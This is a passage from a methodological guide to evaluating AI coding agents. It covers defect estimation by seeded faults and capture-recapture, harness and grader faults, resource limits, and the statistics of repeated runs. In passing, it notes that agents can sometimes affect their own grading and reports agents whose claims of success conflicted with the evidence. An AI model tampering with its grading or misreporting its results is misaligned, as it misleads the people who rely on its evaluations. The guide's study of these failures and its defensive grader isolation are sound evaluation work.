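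With the corrected rules, the scanner flagged 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the scanner had far more code to check. The rate per line was about the same for every agent and for people. Kraishan calls the flagged lines "smells", since a text pattern can't show that an attacker could exploit them. Before counting hits, a researcher should read a sample from each rule and run the scanner on code with planted defects.

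### Reverts and repairs

Some defects come to light only after people start using the software. If a change causes enough trouble, a maintainer may revert it, which means undoing the whole change. Kraishan looked for reverts within 90 days of merging:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
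| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. But users choose their agent and its tasks, so Codex may have had easier ones. Codex also creates a pull request only after its user approves, while Copilot can open a draft by itself. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that the median Codex pull request was merged half a minute after it opened. So people had probably looked at many of them beforehand and discarded the bad ones, which would then be missing from the data.

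The revert rates are also approximate. Kraishan looked for reverts in later commit messages, but only for the file that each pull request had changed most. This search misses bad code that a programmer rewrote without saying so, and it might count reverts of somebody else's changes to the same file.

Researchers also measure churn, the amount of later change to new code, and the two studies seem to disagree about it. Popescu and colleagues found that people reworked agents' code somewhat more than human code in the first three weeks, with the clearest difference for Claude Code. Kraishan divided the number of later changes by the size of the pull request and found that Claude Code had the lowest churn of all, about a tenth of the human figure. But Claude Code's pull requests were nearly ten times as long as people's, and without the division the difference was negligible. The studies also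 covered different projects. Kraishan used popular ones, while more than half of the agents' pull requests in the other study came from projects that nobody had marked as a favourite.

Neither measure counts defects directly. People rewrite code because they found a bug, but also because they changed their minds or wanted a new feature. A project that nobody uses may have no reverts even if its code is bad.

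For a single agent-built program, a researcher can read every repair in the project's history and ask which earlier test or review should have caught the defect. The method used for CRBugBench, which traces repaired lines back to the change that introduced them, can miss features that the agent left out. If somebody later added such a feature, the repair may consist entirely of new lines, with no old ones to trace. The researcher therefore needs to count missing features separately.

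### Estimate the missed defects with seeded faults

None of these methods can show directly how many defects remain, but seeded faults offer a way to estimate the number.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher plants 40 faults in a program, and the reviewers find 28 of them, or 70%. They also find 21 real defects. If they found 70% of the real defects too, the program had 21 / 0.7 = 30 real defects, so about 9 remain undetected.

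The estimate depends on whether the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewers found only half of the real defects, there were 42 in total and 21 remain. Chance also affects the estimate. With 40 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 55% to 82%, which gives a total of between 26 and 38 defects.

Software can plant faults automatically by making small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". This is called mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. Mutants take little effort to produce, but they may be easier to find than real defects. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests typically caught about 95% of mutants, but only 85.1% of the seeded faults that people and other models had designed to be realistic. Researchers have to leave out mutants that don't change the program's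 behaviour.

It's better to plant faults that copy mistakes agents are known to make, such as those in Luu's experiment, or old bugs from the program's repair history. The faults should also include missing features, which mutation rarely produces. Whoever plants the faults shouldn't review the program, and has to remove them all afterwards.

### Estimate the missed defects from two detectors

The second method relies on the overlap between what two detectors find, so it needs no planted faults. The detectors may be people, models or tools. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

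Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects and another finds 20, with 12 of them on both lists (these numbers are invented too). The first reviewer found 12 of the second reviewer's 20 defects, or 60%. If that reviewer found 60% of all defects, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, if the detectors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

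Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different defects, so they probably missed 12. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts the method requires: defects found only by the first detector (18 here), only by the second (8), and by both (12).

The researcher has to remove false alarms before applying the formula. If each reviewer in the example also reported 10 problems that weren't real, the formula would give 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, twice the right answer. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same defect.

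### Why the overlap estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that each detector is no more likely to find a defect the other found than one the other missed. Suppose the program in the example has another 20 defects that neither reviewer can notice. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70 and the reviewers missed 32 defects instead of 12.

The estimate can be too low even if both reviewers could find any of the defects. For example, a program might have 30 easy defects, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each reviewer would find about 27, and they would share about 19.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives about 37 defects instead of 60, because the reviewers agree on so many of the easy defects that few seem to be left.

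Two studies provide the counts needed to try the formula on sets of defects whose size is known. In Song's study, Claude and GPT-5.4 used fresh sessions to review 30 short programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written, which contained 150 planted errors. In CRBugBench, the two detectors are the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5.

| Detectors | Found by each | Shared | Estimated total | Known total |
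|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude (Song) | 37 and 29 | 21 | 51 | 150 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 |
| People and Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | 500 and about 719 | about 398 | about 903 | 1,000 |

All three estimates are too low, and the estimates of missed defects are proportionally further off. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors between them and missed 65, compared with the formula's estimate of 17 missed. People and Opus 5 missed about 179 of the known bugs, more than twice the formula's estimate of 82, because Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed.

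The two reviews by Claude gave the worst estimate. The Claude run in the second row was the best of three, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but pairing that run with either of the other two still gives an estimate below 80. Song matched findings to errors with a script that nobody checked by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Using related models as reviewers is an even greater problem when one of them built the program. A builder tests its work and repairs the defects it finds, so the remaining defects tend to be of kinds it misses. If it misinterpreted the specification, a reviewer based on the same model may misinterpret it in the same way. Running that reviewer ten times could produce ten very similar lists and too low an estimate of the defects missed.

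Sion and April's study couldn't show whether related models miss each other's real mistakes, because the builder's own programs had no known defects and the verifiers were tested on faults that somebody else had planted. The verifier that used the builder's model found 95.4% of these faults, and a verifier from another company found 85.1%. That seems to favour using the same model, but the study compared only one pair of models, and the second may have been weaker at this job.

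Using more detectors can help when some defects are harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for this, or for some testers being better than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. But no formula can account for a defect that every detector is certain to miss, like the medical rule that went unnoticed in 20 reviews.

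It therefore makes sense to choose detectors that work in different ways, such as a person who knows the subject and a model from a different family than the builder. But if they differ too much, the estimate can be too high. A password scanner and a person checking arithmetic might share no findings, and the formula would then divide by zero. Both detectors should look for the same kinds of defect. If they do, and somebody has removed the false alarms, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum.

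## Separate the agent's errors from those of the evaluation harness

Benchmark results usually reach the reader as a list of passes and failures, whereas reviews, scans and repair histories start from software that somebody can examine. The agent may not have caused every failure listed. The container may have run out of memory, the disk may have filled up during grading, or the grader may never have run.

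### Where a recorded failure can arise

| Source | Example | Counts against the product? | Counts against the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It writes a leap-year rule that gives 2100 an extra day. | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | It deletes a test's output before the model has read it. | Yes | No |
| Computing environment | The container runs out of memory while the agent installs a library. | Only if the limit is part of the task | Only if the limit is part of the task |
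| Evaluation harness | It never calls the grader and stores a score of zero. | No | No |
| Grader | It rejects a correct program, or can't start because the disk is full. | No | No |

Scaffold errors are the only ones whose assignment depends on what the study claims. A scaffold's bugs count as defects if the claim is about the product, as explained earlier, but not if it is about the model, which might have succeeded in another scaffold.

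In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, which they call harnesses. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70% in the OpenCode scaffold and 78% to 79% in the other two. The difference was associated with responses that hit a length limit, which OpenCode left unfinished. Those failures matter to anyone considering Qwen in OpenCode, but they are weak evidence of how well Qwen can code.

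Scaffold bugs are probably common, because developers leave much of the scaffold code untested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, 2026) studied ten widely used agent systems and found that the existing tests ran, on average, only 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output. Their test generator then found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed.

Some failures arise from the combination of a model and a scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 300 office and programming tasks. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode scaffold but only 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used Goose's command line, which can read files. Either a change to Goose or a better response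 from Qwen would have prevented these errors, so blaming only one of them would be misleading.

### Check one failed run

These checks go from the cheapest to the most laborious.

1. Confirm that grading happened. Look for the grader's own output, such as a list of the tests it ran. A zero in the score column isn't enough, because some evaluation harnesses also store a zero when the grader hasn't run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend keeping the grader's input, criteria and decision in the log with the agent's submission.

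2. Run the reference solution in the same environment, with the same memory, time limit and network access. If it fails, the agent's failure tells you nothing yet. A reference solution that passed when the benchmark was new may fail later. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, had to repair 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. In nine of them, outside software or data that the task relied on had changed. Another eight didn't give at least one valid solution enough resources to finish consistently. The reference solution may also need less memory than another correct approach, so its success doesn't completely rule out a fault in the environment.

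3. Repeat the grading, then the run. If the same saved program gets a different verdict the second time, the fault is in the grading. If the agent passes on a new run, that proves much less, because agents vary by chance. When Liu and Han reran agents on 45 hard tasks with nothing changed, the outcome typically changed on 13% of the tasks.

4. Read the trajectory. Find the earliest step that could explain the failure and work out which component produced it. An error message from the agent's program and one from the container can look alike in a log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats checking that an evaluation worked as intended as a purpose in its own right, and notes that this requires knowing the task setup, the environment and what the agent had been told.

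5. If the evidence still doesn't settle the question, record the failure as unresolved. Many researchers will be tempted to put it down to the agent, since the agent is what they are studying, but that turns missing evidence into a finding.

It is best to write the rules for repeating or excluding a run before seeing any scores, because a researcher may otherwise look harder for grounds to discount a failure by a favourite agent. Researchers also need to check a sample of the passes, for the reasons given earlier.

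### Runs that never reached the grader

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows how much can go wrong without the first of these checks. Liu examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' scores and records of their runs. In one of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, an agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing flight bookings in a database. The grader then checks the database.

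HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, one written for this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one meant for any task (the Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose agent is worse at specialised work.

The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. The grader starts when a conversation formally ends, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal, and in those cases the grader never started and HAL stored a score of zero.

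Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions, without rerunning the agents, and graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks whose correct solution only looks things up. An agent can pass these by doing nothing, because any conversation that leaves the database unchanged passes, but the grader had applied that rule to Tool-Calling all along. The Generalist's pass rate also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change to the database, and in each of the 23 newly passing conversations the agent had made the required change. The Generalist still scored lower than Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, though some of those gaps are too small to mean much.

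This example comes from customer service, but the same thing can happen in coding. A coding agent's evaluation harness also has to determine when a run has ended and what to collect, and a new scaffold may end its runs in a way the harness wasn't built to handle.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, reports several such problems in a coding study of 800 planned runs. The first round of grading produced 85 errors because the disk was full. Arjmandi discarded the results of 114 suspect runs and graded those runs again without errors. In an earlier phase, an OpenAI account ran out of credit, and 72 runs in a row ended in what looked like agent errors. Arjmandi repeated runs that failed for such reasons up to twice each. Of the 800 planned runs, 792 received a verdict, and the paper reports the other eight as never graded.

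Time limits raise a similar problem. Arjmandi's evaluation harness stopped each agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever code it had written. Of 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 passed. An early design document had said to count every timeout as a failure, which would have hidden these working solutions. They should count as successes in a claim about whether the agent can solve the task, but not in a claim about whether a user would see it finish in time. Reporting both the pass rate and the share of runs that finished avoids having to choose.

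Readers can rarely check any of this from a published score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (*Rollout Cards*, 2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped these runs without a visible count, and some counted them in the score as ordinary results. They also regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the reporting rule could move a score by up to 20.9 points.

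### Errors in the logs

The records that researchers use to explain a score can be wrong too. Besides the missing grades, Liu found that HAL had overstated many costs. HAL's software logged some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the inner function it called, and counted both. Of 134 runs, 70 were listed at exactly double their true cost and 46 at the right cost. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Uneven doubling can change how agents rank on cost, whereas doubling every cost would not.

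Arjmandi had a different double-counting problem. AI companies charge less for recently processed text that they have kept in a cache. Some software includes these cached tokens (pieces of text) in its count of input tokens, and some reports them separately. Arjmandi's program assumed they were separate whenever it found them under certain names. One scaffold used those names but had already included the cached tokens in its input count, so the program counted them twice. It logged a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of which were cache reads or writes, as having 1,950.

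The first version of the paper based its cost comparison on those logs. The corrected version withdraws those figures and estimates that this scaffold cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the model makers' own scaffolds. Arjmandi also compared the corrected totals with the money that had left the accounts. The two agreed within 4% for OpenAI, but more than a quarter of the spending on Anthropic's models had no matching record. Depending on which runs used that money, either scaffold could have been cheaper for Anthropic's model. Comparing logs with bills is a simple check that more studies should do.

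HAL's action logs also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. The TAU-bench grader works out what the database should contain by performing the correct actions in the same software environment that the agent used. That environment adds every action to one list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete correct solution. Anyone reading those records would think that the agent had solved the task, or at least had known how to.

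A coding study could make the same mistake if its evaluation harness copied test files or the reference solution into the agent's folder before saving the folder. To prevent this, the harness can save the agent's work before grading starts and label every logged action with the component that produced it.

Liu also found faults in regrading, which can repair missing grades. The regrading command for a related benchmark, τ²-bench, failed to recognise the type of agent in four files. It rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools, so the customer's actions had no effect. The command printed warnings about individual actions but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. Before relying on new verdicts, a researcher should regrade some runs whose correct results are known.

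Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate how much work an update requires. When the first number changes, agents have to run again, for example because a task has a new prompt or more memory. When the second number changes, only the grader is different, so regrading saved runs is enough. When the third number changes, old results remain valid.

HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's three findings about their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings to it. But in early November 2026 the published archives still contained the original errors, so researchers who download old runs need to look for such warnings separately.

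### Change the scaffold and keep the model

Reading one trajectory can suggest that a scaffold caused a failure. Researchers measure how much scaffolds matter in general by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds.

Arjmandi did this with two models on 80 private coding tasks. Each model ran each task twice in its maker's scaffold and twice in deepagents, which works with models from many companies.

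| Model | Solved in the maker's scaffold | Solved in deepagents | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither result shows a clear advantage for either scaffold, but the intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The Opus average may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse than deepagents on 61 tasks from real projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

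Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds on 50 tasks, most of them small enough to be due to chance. However, tokens used per solved task varied 40-fold. The choice of scaffold may therefore affect a team's bill more noticeably than the quality of its code.

None of these differences means much until one knows how much results vary between identical runs. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as running the agent again. When a scaffold was the only one to solve a task in one run, it was generally not the only one to solve that task in the next. So if an agent fails a task in one scaffold and passes it in another, that is poor evidence that the scaffold caused the failure.

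Some pairings of scaffold and model did show larger effects. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, as described above, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat one of the other scaffolds by 14 points on the hard tasks. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

Scaffolds may also matter more when a model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens, which a few long files could fill. The standard scaffold supplied the whole conversation in order. A modified version shortened old tool outputs as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. It raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. According to Arjmandi, the change made almost no difference when the model had plenty of space. An evaluator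 who used the standard scaffold with the tight limit would have attributed many failures to the model that better context handling could prevent.

### Errors that nobody could classify

Yao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for errors in a much larger set of trajectories, 6,864 runs from Harness-Bench. People reviewed the uncertain cases, and each label had to cite specific events in the run.

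| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one confirmed error | 3,079 | 45% |
| No confirmed error | 2,318 | 34% |
| Not enough evidence to classify | 1,467 | 21% |

The researchers deliberately sampled runs with different scores, so these shares don't measure how common errors are across the benchmark. Still, they suggest that about one run in five may remain unclassified even when trajectories are available, so a study that reports a cause for every failure has probably guessed at some of them.

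Two people independently labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched exactly in 97 cases, and each person agreed with the model about as often. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but weaker evidence about what caused a run to fail, because an agent can make an error and still succeed. In the main sample, 403 of the 1,400 runs with full marks contained a confirmed error. Someone who reads a failed run and stops at the first mistake may therefore blame one that did not affect the result.

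Agents fully recovered from about 90% of their faulty tool calls, such as asking for a file with the wrong tool. But they recovered from only 7 of 962 verification errors, in which an agent's check or claim of success conflicted with the evidence or left out part of the request. This is probably because a faulty tool call usually produces an error message and a faulty check doesn't. When a failed run contains both kinds of error, the verification error is more likely to have caused the failure.

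These labels describe what agents did and don't cover faults in the evaluation harness. A run with no confirmed agent error may have failed because of a grader fault, or it may contain an agent error that the evidence doesn't show. The researchers had already confirmed that a reference solution for every task got full marks, which makes grader faults less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Memory and time limits

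A coding agent needs memory and processor time to install software and run tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much these resources affect scores. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container the benchmark's recommended amount and stopped it as soon as it used more. The most generous setting had no limit.

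When Anthropic went from the strictest resource limit to no limit, failures of the computing environment fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%, and the agent's score rose by 6 points. Most of the drop in failures came before most of the rise in score. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut environment failures to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut environment failures by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4.

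The extra memory had begun to make the tasks easier. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install several large Python libraries. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models do the calculation with Python's built-in tools and need much less memory.

Whether such a crash is the agent's error depends on what the task is supposed to measure. If the program has to be built on a small machine, an agent that ignores the memory limit has made a mistake. If the limit is only a setting on the researcher's server, the crash is a result of the server's configuration and shouldn't count against the agent. A benchmark should specify which case applies, and its task instructions should include any limit the agent is supposed to respect.

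The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points in an experiment with 227 tasks and ten runs of each. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points sceptically unless the agents had matching resources. It also recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which it is stopped, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end the run.

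Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the final score. They also gave agents eight hours for each task. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors, so fewer of its failures should need this kind of investigation.

### Keep the grader separate from the agent

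Agents can sometimes affect their own grading, because the evaluation harness often has to run their code to test it. The remedy is to isolate the grader. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes a design called SplitBench that divides the work among three places.

The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs the code there on the test inputs. A separate, trusted program sends the inputs and checks the outputs against the expected answers, which never enter an environment that runs the agent's code. Each test, or group of related tests, gets a new environment, so nothing left over from one can affect the next.

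Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert existing benchmarks to this design, keeping the original instructions and tests. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new graders gave the same result as the original ones on 98.7% of agents' attempts. Researchers who convert a benchmark should still examine the attempts where the results differ, since either grader could be wrong.

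Isolation also prevents some accidents. In HAL, the grader added its actions to the agent's record, which can't happen if the grader has its own environment and log. Isolation can't make up for weak tests, though.

### Put limits on the corrected score

Often a researcher finds that some recorded failures were wrong but can't settle all of them. The corrected score is then a range. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 runs:

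| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Recorded as a pass | 120 |
| Recorded as a failure, but the program was correct | 15 |
| Recorded as a failure, but never graded | 20 |
| Recorded as a failure, and the failure stands | 45 |

The published score is 120/200, or 60%. The 15 wrongly failed runs raise it to 135/200, or 67.5%. That is the lowest possible corrected score, because it assumes that all 20 ungraded runs would have failed. If they would all have passed, the score is 155/200, or 77.5%. In general, with *P* recorded passes, *W* wrongly failed runs and *U* ungraded runs out of *N*, the corrected score lies between

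(*P* + *W*) / *N* and (*P* + *W* + *U*) / *N*.

This assumes all recorded passes are sound. If 12 of the 120 were wrong, both limits would fall by 6 percentage points. Failures the researcher has marked as unresolved should be counted with the ungraded runs. If 10 of the 45 remaining failures were unresolved, the upper limit would rise to 82.5%.

A range can still be enough to correct a ranking. Suppose a second agent passed 130 of its 200 runs, and careful checks found no errors in its results. Its score of 65% is above the first agent's published 60% but below the first agent's corrected minimum of 67.5%. If the second agent had scored 70% instead, we would have to grade the missing runs to know which agent did better on these runs.

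Dropping the 20 ungraded runs and reporting 135/180, or 75%, is correct only if those runs would have passed as often as the others. This was far from true in HAL's results. Liu's figures imply that the Generalist passed about 59% of the conversations that HAL had graded, but only about 27% of those it hadn't. Dropping the ungraded conversations would have given a score of about 59%, when the score after full grading was 43%. Counting them all as failures gave 30%, which was too low.

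The same calculation applies when a study leaves out whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that passed 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored from about 67% to 71% on all 500.

If the agents' work is still available, grading the missing runs is better than any of these calculations. Otherwise, the researcher should publish the number of ungraded runs next to the score. The range covers only what is unknown about these runs, and another 200 runs by the same agent could score differently by chance.

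## Repeat the runs and work out the uncertainty

Even when every verdict is correct, a score depends partly on chance. In the data-table study, identical runs got different scores. A reader needs to know how much a score would change if the agent tried the same tasks again, and how much if it tried different ones.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt still often produces different text. This happens because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token ranks first.

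*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, both asked to add a method to Django's Paginator, which splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The change of wording may not have decided the outcome, since the runs had many later chances to diverge, but every later step built on different text.

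The same researchers ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable.

Newer models also vary between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build 32 web applications, the grades of Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.025 across three runs. The gap between the two models was 0.001, far too small to show which is better. Claude Fable 5 was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

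Chance affects some tasks much more than others. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

### Three ways to score several attempts

Researchers who run each task several times can report three measures. Pass@1, the average success rate, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed.

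Suppose an agent passes one task 90% of the time and another task 10% of the time, and makes three attempts at each.

| | Average success | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| Hard task | 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 63.5% | 36.5% |

The chances need to be calculated for each task before they are averaged. Starting from the 50% average would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three runs and a 12.5% chance of three successes, which is wrong because no task in the example has a 50% success rate.

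In a real study, nobody knows the true success rates. If an agent passes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. These formulas look at every possible group of *k* runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. The researcher then averages the results over all tasks.

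One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Users benefit from the 52.9% only if they can tell which attempt worked. The 15.5% is more relevant for a job that an agent has to repeat without supervision. Frontier models can also be inconsistent, at least on hard tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, none of seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs.

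The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one with extra training, on office work for five kinds of business. The extra training raised average success by 4 to 15 points, depending on the business. But when each version had 20 attempts per task, both solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

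### Eighty runs on ten tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from companies' private code. One task is to fix a billing service so that each business charges the right tax. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each of the ten tasks eight times, which makes 640 runs, or 80 per combination. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold came first, with 31 passes out of 80 (38.8%).

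If the 80 runs were independent, the standard error of this score (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) would be √(0.388 × 0.612 / 80), or about 5.4 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way.

But eight runs on one task are not eight independent pieces of evidence about how well the agent does this kind of work. If the agent doesn't understand a company's tax rules, it will probably fail the billing task all eight times, and the last seven failures add little to the first. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. For *n* tasks with *m* runs each, the effective sample size is

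*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.6, the 80 runs provide about as much information as 15 independent ones (80 / (1 + 7 × 0.6)), and the margin grows to about 24 points. A score of 38.8% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 63% on tasks of this kind.

The 0.6 is an assumption, since estimating *ρ* requires the results for each task. Other studies suggest that it is reasonable. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for models that wrote short programs in a single reply, with a median of 0.74. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found 0.30 to 0.77 for agents answering research and reasoning questions. No value in this range brings the margin anywhere near 11 points:

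| Assumed correlation | Effective number of runs | 95% margin for a score of 38.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent runs) | 80 | 11 points |
| 0.3 | 26 | 19 points |
| 0.6 | 15 | 24 points |
| 0.74 | 13 | 27 points |
| 1 (same result every time) | 10 | 30 points |

Even these margins are somewhat too small, because the multiplier 1.96 assumes a large sample. With ten tasks, a multiplier of about 2.26 is more appropriate, which widens the 24-point margin to 28 points. Specific Labs publishes its own confidence intervals, so this calculation only illustrates how much the correlation matters.

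A reader who cares only about these ten tasks needs a narrower margin. The tasks are fixed, so the differences between them no longer add uncertainty, and only the chance variation between runs remains. With *ρ* at 0.6, that is 40% of the total variation, and the margin is about 7 points. The simple margin of 11 points is therefore too wide for these ten tasks and too narrow for other tasks like them. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where the simple interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

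A researcher who has the results for each task can estimate the uncertainty without assuming how strongly runs of the same task are correlated. One method is to draw tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, keep all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculate the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used this method on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-5.2 scored 46.3%, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given a margin of about 1 point.

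Runs can also be related because they share code. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents design a code library that other programs are then built on. A flaw in the library can affect all of them, so the study doesn't count them as independent evidence about the library. Tasks from the same company or project shouldn't be treated as independent either, since they share code, conventions and tests.

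### From one project to others

To generalise to new projects, a researcher has to account for differences between projects as well as between runs. If each project gets the same number of runs, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

between-project variance / number of projects + within-project variance / total number of runs.

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula with tasks in place of projects, as do Mustahsan and colleagues. In an invented example, an agent's score out of 100 has a standard deviation of 25 points between projects and 20 points between runs on the same project.

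| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs on one project | √(625/1 + 400/20) | 25.4 points |
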